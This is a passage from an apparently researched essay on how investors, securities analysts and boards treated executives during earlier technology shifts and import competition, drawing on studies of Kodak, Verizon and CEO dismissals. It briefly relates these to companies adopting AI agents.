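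Investors may also reward spending on technology before it produces results. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019), which covers a later wave of technology, found that companies investing in AI had high market values before they had higher revenue or productivity. Investors could have been showing foresight or overconfidence, and it is impossible to tell which from the valuations alone.

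### The dotcom name changes

In the late 1990s, investors might have required little technology adoption before rewarding a company. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that switched to internet-related "dotcom" names. Their abnormal returns were about 74% over the ten days surrounding the announcement, or about $37 million for a company worth $50 million. The gain did not depend on how much of the company's business involved the internet.

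Rau notes that academics regard name changes as essentially cosmetic, so a new name should not affect a company's value. His explanation is that investors in hot markets buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry. Rau and other coauthors found that when internet shares collapsed, investors reacted favorably to companies that removed "dotcom" from their names.

Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, compared companies that had only changed their names with those that had also made other strategic moves. Share prices and trading rose significantly after name changes in general, but the reaction was significantly larger when other strategies accompanied the new name. Investors seem to have valued the new name itself while also taking the company's other moves into account.

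The 74% figure is also less precise than it looks, because the normal return used to calculate it was estimated from an earlier period, when internet shares may have behaved quite differently. Dehning, Richardson and colleagues (2004), in *Reexamining the Value Relevance of E-Commerce Initiatives*, found evidence that the standard method may mismeasure abnormal returns when markets are highly volatile, and proposed a method that doesn't need an earlier period. But an error of this kind would have to be enormous to account for the whole 74%.

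The name changes separate the appearance of adoption from adoption itself. If investors reward the appearance, an executive under pressure can satisfy them by renaming the company without changing its operations. But that works only while investors cannot tell the difference, and the company still has to compete with rivals that have changed how they work. The name change studies measured gains to companies that took fashionable names. They did not measure losses at companies that kept their old names, or what happened to the executives who kept them.

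### New stores replaced old ones

Retailing offers better evidence that companies which held back lost ground. US retailers restructured massively in the 1990s as technology advanced. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used records of individual stores to study the growth in labor productivity. They found that virtually all of it came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed, and almost none from improvements at existing stores.

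An industry's average sales per worker can rise even if none of its surviving firms improve. For example, if an industry has ten stores of equal size, eight with sales of $100,000 per worker and two with sales of $60,000, the average is $92,000. If the two weaker stores close and two new ones open with sales of $140,000 per worker, the average rises 17% to $108,000, though the other eight stores have not changed.

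This resembles the selection Alchian described, and it happened within a decade, faster than a small difference in growth rates would shift market share. New stores can open with new systems and newly trained staff, while an old store has to reorganize around its existing habits. That fits Hitt and colleagues' explanation for the value of computers.

But the retail figures measure productivity, not technology adoption. A store might have closed because it was too small or in the wrong place, and better computers would not have kept it open. Large national chains opened many of the productive new stores, and many of the stores that closed were independent. Chains have advantages in buying and distribution as well as in IT, and the study does not show how much of the productivity gap each advantage explains.

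### Lost stores and lost jobs

A store closure is also weak evidence of what happened to a chief executive. The owner of an independent shop has no board. Owners may lose their livelihood to competition, which is a harsher penalty than most dismissed executives suffer, but no director or investor imposed it. At a chain, the chief executive may get a raise for a successful plan that replaces fifty old stores with fifty new ones, and the statistics would still record fifty closures alongside the fifty openings.

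Customers can also leave a company so gradually that its chief executive serves a full term and retires, but a board can act long before customers have judged the technology.

Research on the timing of computerization's costs suggests when boards might punish an executive, but it does not test whether they do. If a board judges by current profits, an executive who computerizes early is most at risk in the first few years, while one who waits is at risk later. If the board judges by the share price, and investors correctly value training and reorganization, the early adopter might be safe throughout.

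There is almost no direct evidence on whether boards punished executives who were slow to computerize in the 1980s and 1990s. The studies described here tracked share prices, market values, productivity and stores. None matched companies' computer capital with records of which chief executives were forced out, took pay cuts or struggled to find another post. Research on activist hedge funds later connected computer investment with pressure from particular shareholders.

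## When analysts favored the old technology: digital photography and internet telephony, 1990 to 2012

Computers helped retailers and banks do their existing business better, but digital cameras and internet telephony threatened to replace what photography and telephone companies sold. Adopting them meant spending the old product's profits on its replacement. For years, capital markets seem to have discouraged these companies from adopting quickly, even though delay could destroy them. If markets always favored speed, the pressure to adopt should have been strongest in these cases.

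Most of the evidence concerns securities analysts, who work for brokerages and advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell particular shares. Analysts cannot dismiss a chief executive, but their ratings move share prices, and they question executives on quarterly conference calls.

### What analysts noticed

In *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change*, Benner (2010) compared how analysts treated strategies that extended an old technology with how they treated strategies that responded to the new one. For photography, Benner coded 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid from five brokerages, covering 1990 to Polaroid's bankruptcy in 2001.

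Kodak sold products of both kinds. Its Photo CD stored film pictures on a disc, and its Advanced Photo System (APS) was a new film format with some digital features. The DCS 100 was a fully digital camera for professionals. According to *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, analysts mentioned the Photo CD 38 times and APS 144 times between 1990 and 1996, but never mentioned the DCS 100. The press ran 493 articles on Kodak's new digital products in those years, so analysts could hardly have missed them. When analysts upgraded Kodak to "buy" or "strong buy", they consistently cited film.

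An analyst forecasting the next year's earnings could reasonably have said nothing about the DCS 100, because sales of the DCS line were small for a company of Kodak's size. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports that Kodak sold 974 DCS cameras from 1991 to 1994, at $20,000 to $25,000 each. That is at most about $24 million over four years, while Kodak had paid $5.1 billion for the drug maker Sterling in 1988.

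But the products that analysts preferred also did badly. The Photo CD failed with consumers. Kodak and its partners expected to sell eight million APS cameras in 1997 but sold less than half that number, too few to recover the hundreds of millions of dollars they had spent on the system.

Benner found much the same in telephony. Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) carries calls over the internet, and the start-up Vonage brought it to market in 2002. Benner coded 420 reports that analysts at Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank wrote on Verizon, Qwest, SBC and BellSouth between 2002 and 2005. The analysts ignored the four companies' own VoIP products but mentioned the companies' applications to sell long-distance service nearly 800 times.

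Analysts gradually recognized the threat. CBS News' *Wharton Study* quotes Benner's finding that the reports did not mention VoIP until April 2003, and that from 2004 Deutsche Bank's analyst put a standard warning about "technology substitution" in every report. Analysts warned investors about the new technology while giving the companies little credit for responding to it.

Share prices were just as slow to react. Benner's earlier *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (2008) found that the arrival of digital photography and VoIP had little apparent effect on share prices or recommendations for several years. Benner concluded that investors kept rewarding cash from the old business even as its obsolescence became more certain. Alternatively, investors may have seen the threat but thought it was distant. At a discount rate of 10%, losing a dollar of profit in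 fifteen years reduces a company's value today by only 24 cents.

### Pressure to stop investing

Some analysts opposed Verizon's new strategy rather than just ignoring it. In the mid-2000s the company was building a fiber-optic network called FiOS to sell television along with telephone and internet service. In September 2005 Morgan Stanley's analysts called the network's capabilities "second to none", but wrote that "a pull-back on this could make us more constructive on the stock". A month later they encouraged the cable company Comcast to speed up its own digital and VoIP rollout, even though that would also raise short-term spending.

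*Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* (Benner and Ranganathan, 2013) followed five telephone companies and four cable companies from 2001 to 2008, as both groups moved toward the same bundle of services. Analysts were consistently more positive about the cable companies, even after Benner and Ranganathan controlled for financial performance and capabilities.

They attribute the gap to the two groups' different shareholders. Cable shares belonged largely to funds that wanted growth, and telephone shares to funds that wanted steady profits and dividends. Analysts' ratings reflected what those funds wanted. The gap narrowed as the funds rearranged their holdings. By February 2008, a Deutsche Bank analyst was recommending Qwest partly because investors who cared only about a dividend had mostly sold their shares after the company announced a $200 million investment in fiber. The pressure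 on a chief executive therefore depended partly on which shareholders the company already had.

Companies seem to have responded to this pressure. Benner and Ranganathan, in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, studied photography, telephone and newspaper companies facing new technology between 2000 and 2007, with food companies as a comparison. When analysts' ratings worsened, companies in the threatened industries cut capital spending the following year, and the effect was stronger there than in the rest of the sample. Companies that kept spending despite poor ratings were more likely to announce buybacks of their own shares, which usually raise the share price.

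Some executives resisted openly. Ivan Seidenberg, Verizon's chief executive, told analysts in October 2004 that "our Company cannot be afraid of you".

The link between ratings and spending may exist partly because analysts and executives were reacting to the same bad news, and controls for revenue and earnings only partly deal with that. Capital spending also includes equipment for the old technology. The study did not track what happened to the executives who kept investing.

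Analysts eventually changed their minds. Benner and Ranganathan's *Measuring Up?* (2017) traced the shift through conference calls and reports on telephone companies. At first, analysts judged the companies by income and pressed them to reverse their new strategies. Then the companies' results worsened by the old measures, and executives began to describe their plans in terms of growth. Finally, analysts began to favor the investments they had opposed and grew less positive about the strategies they had supported. They even applied the growth standard to a company that was not pursuing growth. An executive who had cut investment to please analysts could therefore face criticism for it a few years later.

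### Why Kodak's board removed Kay Whitmore

It is doubtful whether Kodak was a technology laggard, although it is the usual example of a company that failed because it was slow. Its main difficulty was making money from digital products, according to Vinokurova and Kapoor, who interviewed 27 of its former decision-makers and searched its archives. A Kodak engineer built a portable digital camera in 1975, and internal forecasts from 1978 showed digital photography replacing film in the 2000s. From the early 1980s, a third of the research budget went to digital technology. Managers did hold back the 1975 camera, and they worried about hurting film sales.

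When Kay Whitmore became Kodak's chief executive in 1990, the electronic threat was already public knowledge. In an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1991), he conceded that some people said no company had ever managed to move from one underlying technology to another. Critics therefore had material they could use to accuse him of being slow with digital technology.

Kodak's critics in 1993 complained about costs and profits. Early that year the company hired Christopher Steffen, a finance chief known for cutting costs, and its market value rose by almost $3.5 billion in anticipation, according to The Independent. Steffen quit after about three months. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that criticism of Kodak's financial performance from analysts and large shareholders then peaked.

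On August 6 the board announced that it would replace Whitmore. *Sterling*, a report in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, quotes the board on the need to move "faster and further on operating cost efficiencies and enhanced earnings". Black (1993), in *Kodak to sack 10,000 employees*, likewise attributed the removal to Whitmore's failure to improve profits. Whitmore's obituary in the Los Angeles Times (2004) attributed it to his failure to cut costs fast enough to satisfy investors.

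In their 2022 draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor instead describe the board as dissatisfied with Kodak's digital progress, and add that the purchase of Sterling had not paid off quickly. They cite no source for the board's motive, so the accounts from 1993 deserve more weight, although those accounts may be incomplete because boards do not always reveal their reasons. The directors then hired George Fisher from the electronics company Motorola, which suggests that they cared about digital technology, but the documented complaint against Whitmore was that he was slow to cut costs.

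### What investors wanted from Whitmore's successors

Investors were soon impatient with Fisher too. By October 1994 he had frozen hiring and reduced spending on research and development, but an analyst at Prudential Securities told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that cost-cutting would take "a lot longer than Wall Street expects".

Analysts gave their clearest support for digital investment in 1997, when Kodak lost $440 million on digital projects that Fisher had expected to break even that year. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Cut Management by 20%; Consolidate Plants* wanted Kodak to cut costs elsewhere so that it could fight a price war with Fuji and keep funding digital imaging.

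Fisher's successor, Dan Carp, went much further. In September 2003 Kodak announced that it would make no more major investments in film and would have at least $3 billion for digital investments and acquisitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak Cuts Dividend, Shifts Strategy*. Kodak also cut its dividend by 72%. Before the cut, the dividend was 6.7% of the share price, the highest yield in the Dow Jones index, according to La Monica's *Not a pretty picture* (2003).

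Within a month, investors led by the firm Providence Capital were organizing to make Kodak roll back the plan, and perhaps to shake up its management. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Shareholder Forum (2003), a member of the investment team at Legg Mason, Kodak's largest shareholder, was expected at their meeting. Providence's president called the acquisition strategy "challenging at best".

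Here shareholders threatened executives for committing too much to a new technology. They may have objected only to the lost dividend and the risk of overpaying for acquisitions, not to digital photography itself. Even so, an executive in Carp's position would have learned that moving quickly could be dangerous. Kodak replaced Carp in 2005, when it had the largest share of US digital camera sales, so slow adoption was probably not the reason.

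### Whether the analysts were right

Benner treats a company's survival as the goal, but shareholders need not share that goal. An investor who expects digital cameras to succeed can buy shares in Canon or Sony, and may prefer that Kodak pay out the cash from its film business while that business lasts.

There were good reasons to doubt that digital photography would ever replace the profits from film. Film customers had to keep buying rolls, which digital cameras didn't need. New competitors could also license the main components and hire contract manufacturers to build the cameras (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*). Kodak pushed back the date it expected its digital business to become profitable several times. Its consumer digital cameras became profitable only in the second half of 2003, and the profits were too small to save the company,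 which filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

Suppose a film business will earn $1 billion a year for ten years and then nothing. Its managers can spend $300 million of that each year to build a digital business that will earn $200 million a year after the film profits end. At a discount rate of 10%, the spending costs $1.8 billion in today's money, and the digital profits are worth only $0.8 billion. Shareholders would be $1 billion better off if the company paid out the cash and eventually closed, although its employees would not. The digital business would have to earn about $480 million a year to justify the spending.

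The bankruptcies of Kodak and Polaroid therefore do not prove that analysts were wrong about digital cameras. But analysts were also enthusiastic about APS, an expensive new film system. An analyst who thought film was dying and wanted the cash back should have objected to that too.

### When investors rewarded digital ambitions

More recent evidence suggests that investors reward chief executives' enthusiasm for digital technology. Filatotchev, Lanzolla and Syrigos (2023), in *Impact of CEO's Digital Technology Orientation and Board Characteristics on Firm Value*, studied 156 S&P 500 companies from 2003 to 2019. They used software to measure how closely each chief executive's annual letter to shareholders resembled a popular handbook, *The Digital Transformation Playbook*, and compared the score with the industry average. They measured investors' views with Tobin's Q, the market value of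 a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts.

Companies whose letters focused more on digital technology than their industry's average had higher valuations. Filatotchev and colleagues estimate that each standard deviation further above the average raised Tobin's Q by 4%, although their published coefficient implies an immediate effect nearer 2%. They estimate a gain of 5% where many directors had digital education or experience and 0.8% where few did. The effect was weaker where powerful independent directors lacked such expertise, perhaps because investors expected them to obstruct digital plans.

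Companies whose letters were less digital than the industry average had slightly lower valuations, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The study used this measure only as a control, and the estimate is so imprecise that a penalty for lagging as steep as the reward for leading would also fit the data. Dehning and colleagues had found the same pattern in announcements of computer projects, with a reward for leading and no clear penalty for trailing.

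The study measured what executives wrote, which barely correlated with their companies' spending on research or equipment. Like the dotcom name changes, a letter about digital technology may have raised the share price even if the company had adopted little of it. Causation could also run the other way, if executives wrote more ambitiously when their companies' prospects were improving.

The contrast with Benner's findings probably has several causes. Most companies in the S&P 500 do not sell a product that digital technology replaces. A bank can move its records to cloud computing and keep making loans, but Kodak could not sell digital cameras without helping to end the demand for film. Many companies now facing investors' demands over AI are in a position similar to the bank's. By the 2010s, consultants and governments were also telling every company to become digital, so ambitious plans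 looked normal to investors in a way they had not to analysts in the 1990s, when there was no such consensus.

The two bodies of research also cover actions with different costs. A letter to shareholders costs almost nothing, while Verizon's network and Kodak's acquisitions used cash that some shareholders wanted paid out to them. Investors who welcomed an ambitious letter might still have objected to spending money on the plans in it.

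## How boards treated chief executives during import competition and offshoring, 1993 to 2018

The analysts who urged telephone companies to cut spending could make an executive's job harder, but only a board could fire the executive. From the 1990s onward, researchers collected records of thousands of chief executives' departures from US companies, during years when cheap imports and foreign factories transformed many industries. These studies show how boards acted when the business around an executive changed, but none measured how quickly an executive adopted a technology.

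### How far back boards look

Poor company performance causes more chief executives to leave than are recorded as dismissed. Jenter and Lewellen studied about 3,000 companies from 1993 to 2011 and estimated that 38% to 55% of departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Studies that rely on press reports and the executive's age usually classify only 13% to 21% of departures as forced.

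The range comes from two ways of estimating how many executives would have left regardless of performance. The first, described earlier, uses the departure rate in the best-performing tenth of companies. It puts performance-induced turnover at an average of 4.4% a year out of a total of 11.7%, or 38% of departures. But some executives who left those companies might have stayed if results had been even better. The second method estimates their number from how steeply departures fall as performance improves, which raises the average to 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures.

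Most counts of dismissals omit these cases because researchers classify nearly every departure after age 60 as voluntary. Yet the annual rate of supposedly voluntary departures was 13.7% at the worst-performing 5% of companies, compared with 6.8% at the best-performing 5%.

Long-serving executives also look less secure under the new measure, performance-induced turnover, which falls only from 7.0% in an executive's second year to 5.3% after seventeen years. Forced turnover falls from 4.6% to 1.0% over the same period, and researchers had usually interpreted that decline as a sign that executives become more entrenched.

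Jenter and Lewellen found that boards responded to the last three or four years of results and ignored anything older. If an executive's ability never changes, older results should matter as much as recent ones. In Holmström's model, employers also react less to each new result as the record grows longer, but boards showed little sign of this during an executive's first ten years. One explanation is that how well an executive suits a company changes often, so old results stop being a good guide.

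A board with such a short memory could misjudge both early adoption and caution. The retailer in the earlier example spent $10 million on computerizing and was still behind its rival after four years. A board that judged by profits would see only the cost, but one that judged by share returns might not, if investors understood the plan. A board could also undervalue human approvals that guard against a rare loss, because it would probably be reviewing years in which they had prevented nothing.

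### When the whole industry does badly

Boards were more likely to dismiss their chief executives when the whole industry did badly. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 3,365 departures from 1993 to 2009, 875 of them forced. They found that the chance of dismissal doubled when an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th. A fall in the stock market as a whole had a similar but smaller effect. Earlier research had suggested that boards mostly avoid blaming executives for bad luck by comparing the company with its rivals.

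Boards were much more likely to dismiss underperforming chief executives when the industry was doing badly than when it was doing well. An industry downturn added little risk for executives who were beating their rivals.

Jenter and Kanaan offer three kinds of explanation. In an industry with only a few companies, an executive's decisions may also affect rivals' results, so the executive is partly responsible for the industry's performance. A slump may also reveal weaknesses that good times hide, or require skills the executive lacks. Or boards may mistakenly blame the executive for events no one at the company controlled.

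Any of these would weaken the protection that executives get from all being slow, like the runners in Alchian's example who were safe as long as everyone loafed. If a newcomer with better technology cuts the profits of every established company, boards may start dismissing the executives who trail even slightly.

Researchers dispute how much weight this finding deserves. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, found that the link between turnover and industry performance was "both weak and fragile", and that small changes in the statistical model could alter the conclusion. The link between turnover and a company's own abnormal performance held up in every version of the model. It is therefore safe to say that chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs when their company trails its industry, but the claim that an industry slump doubles that risk is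 much less certain.

### When the business itself changes

An executive who has done well for years may lose the job because the job has changed. *Adapt or Perish* (Guay, Taylor and Xiao, 2014) tested this idea on 13,878 company-years from 1992 to 2008. The sample excluded banks and utilities, and included only chief executives who had held the post for at least three years, so that each had presumably suited the company at first.

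To measure change, they averaged a figure such as capital spending across an industry and calculated its percentage change from one year to the next, ignoring whether it was a rise or a fall. They call this an industry shock, and a 20% rise and a 20% fall both count as a shock of 20%. They then estimated whether shocks made dismissal more likely over the next two years among executives whose companies had similar share returns, profits and other characteristics.

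Guay and colleagues ran the test two ways. The first pooled all industries, so its results could reflect lasting differences between industries such as software and steel. The second compared each industry only with itself in other years. The table uses their coefficients to show how many percentage points a 100% change would add to the chance of dismissal, which averaged 10% over two years.

| What changed in the industry | All industries pooled | Each industry compared with itself |
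|---|---|---|
| **Total assets** | 1 | 1 |
| **Growth prospects (market value relative to assets)** | 3 | 2, not significant |
| **Capital investment** | 1 | 1 |
| **Research and development** | 0.1 | 0, not significant |
| **Sales** | 2 | 1 |
| **Competition (concentration of the industry)** | 2 | 1, not significant |
| **Globalization (US share of sales)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Advertising** | 0, not significant | 0, not significant |

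Shocks to growth prospects and competition raised dismissals only in the pooled test. Shocks to assets, sales, investment and globalization raised them in both tests, but the effects are small. In the steel industry, for example, investment rose by 25% in 1993, which by these rounded coefficients would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of dismissal. The effects look larger when Guay and colleagues compare the 10% of cases with the biggest shocks to the 10% with the smallest. The chance of dismissal then differs by 2.0 percentage points for globalization, 1.7 for sales and 1.4 for assets.

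Research and development spending is the item most closely related to technology, and it has almost no effect on dismissals. The pooled estimate implies that doubling an industry's research spending would add only one dismissal per thousand executives over two years. This is modest evidence against the idea that boards punish slowness whenever technology changes. But research spending is a poor measure of adoption. Retailers spent heavily on computers in the 1990s without doing much research of their own, and a company can use AI agents built by someone else without doing any.

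All eight shocks are at best a proxy for new technology. Each also has the same value for every company in an industry in a given year, whether the company adapted first or last. The study therefore shows that boards dismiss slightly more executives when an industry changes, but not that they dismiss those who adapt slowly.

The definition of dismissal is also a problem. Guay and colleagues counted any departure as forced if the company's shares had trailed its industry by more than 26% that year, whatever reason the company gave. This rule probably catches some disguised dismissals, but it makes poor share performance part of the definition of dismissal, the outcome they were trying to explain.

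After large changes in an industry's assets, investment or sales, boards also gave more weight to the current year's share returns and less to the previous year's when judging executives. The estimates imply that in an industry whose assets had doubled, a good previous year would give an executive no protection.

### Two executives who lost their jobs

Guay and colleagues illustrate their argument with two departures. In 1993 David Morton, the chief executive of the aluminum company Alcan, agreed to leave a year earlier than planned. He and his successor had disagreed about how to respond to low prices and cheap Russian metal, and the company wanted to become a low-cost producer. The case is an awkward example, because the study uses it to illustrate the steel industry's strong recovery that year, while Alcan made aluminum and was in the worst slump in its history. Morton was also about to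 turn 64.

The second case is closer to slow adoption. Eckhard Pfeiffer built Compaq into the world's largest maker of personal computers, which it sold largely through shops and dealers. Dell sold directly to customers by telephone and mail, and by 1997 was pushing hard into web sales. Compaq's board ousted Pfeiffer in April 1999, and its chairman cited "increasing complexity and changes in our business".

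Six of the 22 computer executives in the sample lost their jobs in the two years after 1997. Pfeiffer may have been slow to adopt a new way of selling, but computer prices were also falling fast and Compaq was struggling to stay profitable. As with Kodak's Kay Whitmore, it is impossible to tell how much the board's decision to remove him was about strategy rather than profits.

### Who was protected from these shocks

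The effect of a shock depended on who owned the company and how secure the executive was. Guay and colleagues measured ownership by "activist" institutions, by which they meant the 18 largest US public pension funds, not hedge funds. When these funds owned more of a company, shocks to assets, investment, sales and competition led to significantly more dismissals. The evidence for globalization shocks was weaker. The estimates imply that if an industry's investment doubled, there would be almost no additional dismissals where the funds owned 2% of the shares, and about one per hundred executives where they owned 4%. Ownership by institutions in general made no significant difference.

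Chief executives who also chaired the board were safer from dismissal when competition changed. If an industry's concentration changes by 10%, about the average, and the pension funds own 3% of a company, the chance of dismissal rises by about 0.7 percentage points when someone else chairs the board and hardly at all when the chief executive does. These estimates leave length of service aside. But chairing the board made no practical difference to the effect of investment shocks, and executives who held both posts were, if anything, more exposed to dismissal when growth prospects changed.

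Long tenure as chief executive reduced the effect of shocks to assets, research spending and, less certainly, globalization. Ten more years in office were enough to cancel the effect of asset shocks. Guay and colleagues interpret this mostly as entrenchment, but acknowledge that adaptable executives may last longer in the job.

Chief executives who kept their jobs can be ranked by how often changes like those in their industries led to dismissal. Companies run by the top fifth later earned about 0.9 percentage points less on their assets each year than those run by the bottom fifth. This suggests that some boards were too patient with executives who could not adapt, though upheaval may also lower profits whoever is in charge.

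### What happened when tariffs fell

Tariff cuts are a better test because they originate outside the company and expose only some industries to new competition. When the United States lowers a tariff on imported furniture, for instance, every domestic furniture maker faces cheaper imports, however well it is managed.

Dasgupta, Li and Wang (2017), in *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and Forced CEO Turnover*, compared chief executive dismissals in the three years before and after major tariff cuts with dismissals in industries without one. They studied 93 manufacturing industries from 1993 to 2005. They counted a tariff cut as major if it was more than three times the industry's median cut and the government did not reverse it within three years. By this standard, 61 of the 93 industries had at least one major cut. They excluded exporters, which might have gained from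 lower tariffs abroad under the same trade agreements.

Over the whole period, boards dismissed about 4.6% of chief executives a year on average. A major tariff cut raised that rate by 2.0 percentage points, or 43%. When Dasgupta and colleagues also controlled for board size and independence, which shrank the sample by about 30%, the increase was 1.2 points. After a major cut, dismissals also became about 27% more sensitive to poor profits and poor share returns.

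Several checks suggest that the tariff cuts caused the dismissals. Dismissals did not rise before the cuts, and only the larger cuts had a significant effect. When the researchers assigned each industry a random year for its cut, the effect disappeared. The result also held for cuts made under broad international agreements, which a single struggling industry was unlikely to have influenced.

A second team studied 910 companies in 114 US manufacturing industries from 1992 to 2012. According to UCCS's *How increased competition from tariffs affects CEO turnover within domestic firms*, companies were 3.8% more likely to change their chief executive after an unexpected increase in competition, counting both forced and voluntary departures. Exporters again showed no such increase. The agreement between the two studies makes the finding more credible, though both used US tariff cuts from overlapping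 years.

In an earlier version of the first study, *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* (2014), Dasgupta, Li and Wang also report that executives forced out after a tariff cut were less likely to get another executive job or a board seat. Those who left voluntarily had no such difficulty.

### Whether boards were punishing slowness

After a tariff cut, boards seem to have wanted chief executives who could cut costs. When they hired from another listed company, it tended to be one that had lower costs and had sold more plants and other assets. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that cost-cutting is hard to learn quickly, so a board facing cheap imports is better off replacing an executive who has never done it. Companies that dismissed their chief executive improved more afterward than similar companies in the same industry that did not.

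Executives who had neglected new machinery would probably have had high costs and been at risk, as would those who had bought too much of it, paid too many managers or kept a loss-making division. The study did not separate these cases or measure technology.

The dismissals may simply have been a penalty for poor results. Dasgupta and colleagues compared executives with similar profits and share returns, but they measured both relative to the industry average. A tariff cut reduces profits across the whole industry, and this comparison leaves out that fall. If boards also punish executives for industry-wide slumps, as Jenter and Kanaan found, some of the additional dismissals could be a reaction to it. The improvement afterward suggests that the dismissals were useful, but it does not show what the boards were reacting to.

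Nearly all of the increase in dismissals came from companies with weak governance, such as those with strong takeover defenses, few independent directors or low institutional ownership, where the dismissal rate rose by about three percentage points. Boards at well-governed companies mostly kept the chief executive and tied pay more closely to results.

This result is consistent with Guay and colleagues' finding that entrenchment protected executives from shocks if that protection fails when a shock is large enough. The typical shock in *Adapt or Perish* was a change of about 10% in an industry's figures, which a loyal board could ignore. A major tariff cut could threaten a weak company's survival, and directors who did nothing then risked lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Well-governed companies may also have replaced their least efficient executives before the tariffs fell. An entrenched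 executive could therefore be slow to adopt AI for years and still lose the job quickly if rivals' costs fell far enough.

### The missing evidence on offshoring

Offshoring, or moving work to lower-wage countries, resembles adopting AI agents in some ways. Companies expected it to reduce labor costs, they could see rivals doing it, and any damage to quality or control could take years to appear. If boards punished executives who were slow to offshore, that would be a useful precedent for AI agents.

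No known study shows that boards dismissed chief executives for refusing to offshore. The closest evidence is the globalization shock in *Adapt or Perish*, which had the largest effect when Guay and colleagues compared the most and least affected cases. But it measures where an industry's sales come from, not where its factories are. The tariff studies show that boards replaced executives when cheap imports arrived. Moving production abroad was one way to respond, but neither study recorded which executives had done so and which had refused.

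Event studies of offshoring announcements cannot show how investors reacted to companies that kept their work at home, because those companies had nothing to announce. The studies of computer projects have the same weakness.

Research on pay provides only slightly more evidence. Kevin Hallock's *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance* (1998) found that chief executives who announced layoffs earned more and received larger raises than those who did not. The difference disappeared after controlling for company size and other lasting company differences, so boards do not seem to have been rewarding the layoffs. Wolfgang Keller and William Olney's *Globalization and Executive Compensation* (2017) found that executives' pay rose with their companies' exports, even when exports grew for reasons unrelated to the executives' decisions, but did not fall when exports shrank. This is evidence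 that companies rewarded foreign expansion, but not that they penalized executives who did not expand abroad.

Chief executives' pay also became more sensitive to performance as imports took a larger share of the market, according to earlier work by Vicente Cuñat and Maria Guadalupe that Dasgupta and colleagues cite. An executive paid this way has a reason to offshore if doing so will raise profits soon.

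### Owners who tolerate a bad year

Some shareholders make an executive's job safer. *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) found that companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension and mutual funds, innovated more. It compared two explanations. One is that managers are lazy and institutions force them to work. The other is that managers avoid innovation because they could be fired if it fails, and institutions reduce that risk by learning enough about the company to tell bad luck from bad management.

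Aghion and colleagues found that institutional shareholders mattered more for innovation where competition was strong. This fits the explanation that managers fear for their careers, since competition makes innovation riskier because rivals may get there first. If managers were lazy instead, institutional shareholders should matter less under strong competition, which would already keep managers busy. Aghion and colleagues also found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company.

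This is the best evidence that owners can protect an executive whose decisions reduce profits for a while. But it concerns executives who took risks with new ideas, and it may not apply to those who hold back. A fund that accepts a bad year because it understands a research program might be less forgiving if profits fell because the company had limited its use of AI agents. A cautious executive would likewise need shareholders who knew enough about the risks to understand the reason for the caution.

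In the tariff results, dismissals rose at companies where institutions owned little. This is consistent with institutions being patient, but Dasgupta and colleagues argue instead that institutions had already pushed weak executives out. The pension funds that Guay and colleagues studied seem to have been less patient, which suggests that the kind of institution matters as much as the size of its stake. Institutions can also lose patience. In a summary of their research, Jenter and Lewellen report more turnover caused by poor performance around the time institutions sell off their shares.

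### What a dismissal costs the directors

Directors have personal reasons to hesitate before dismissing a chief executive. Guay and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Lucian Taylor that boards behave as if a dismissal costs 5.9% of the company's assets. Only 1.3% is a cost to shareholders, and the other 4.6% reflects the directors' own reluctance. At a company with $10 billion in assets, the board would act only if it expected a new executive to add at least $590 million, although shareholders would benefit from anything above $130 million. Guay and colleagues put the four-year cost of keeping an executive who could not adapt at about 2.8% of assets, or $280 million for the same company, which is enough for shareholders to want a dismissal but too little for the board to act.

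Boards' reluctance to dismiss a chief executive may be partly justified, because shareholders appear to think less of directors who do so. In *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2021) studied outside directors who sat on several boards. When a director helped force out a chief executive at one company, the study looked at that director's next election at another. This separates the director's reputation from the troubles of the first company.

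The share of votes that shareholders withheld from these directors rose by 1.2 percentage points more than it did for other directors in the same industry and year, an increase of about 20% from an average of roughly 6%. Directors of companies that performed just as badly but kept their chief executive did not lose the same support, so shareholders were apparently reacting to the dismissal as well as to the results. Directors also lost no support elsewhere when a chief executive died suddenly, which creates a great deal of work for a board too, so the lost votes were not simply a result of directors being too busy to do their other jobs properly.

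Von Meyerinck and colleagues conclude that shareholders see a dismissal as a sign that the board failed to supervise the executive. Directors' reputations suffered only in certain cases, including when the board had no full succession plan, and the researchers found no group of directors whose reputation improved. One of their examples is the department store chain J.C. Penney, which dismissed Ron Johnson in April 2013 after his rapid overhaul of its stores drove customers away. Within hours, an analyst called for the whole board to resign.

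The vote itself is a mild punishment, since a director who loses 7% of the votes instead of 6% keeps the seat, but the longer-term effects may be more serious. The directors replaced the seats they lost, but at smaller companies. The governance magazine Board Agenda reported in January 2025 that a later version of the research found the drop in votes lasted three years and these directors were more likely to stop serving on boards altogether.

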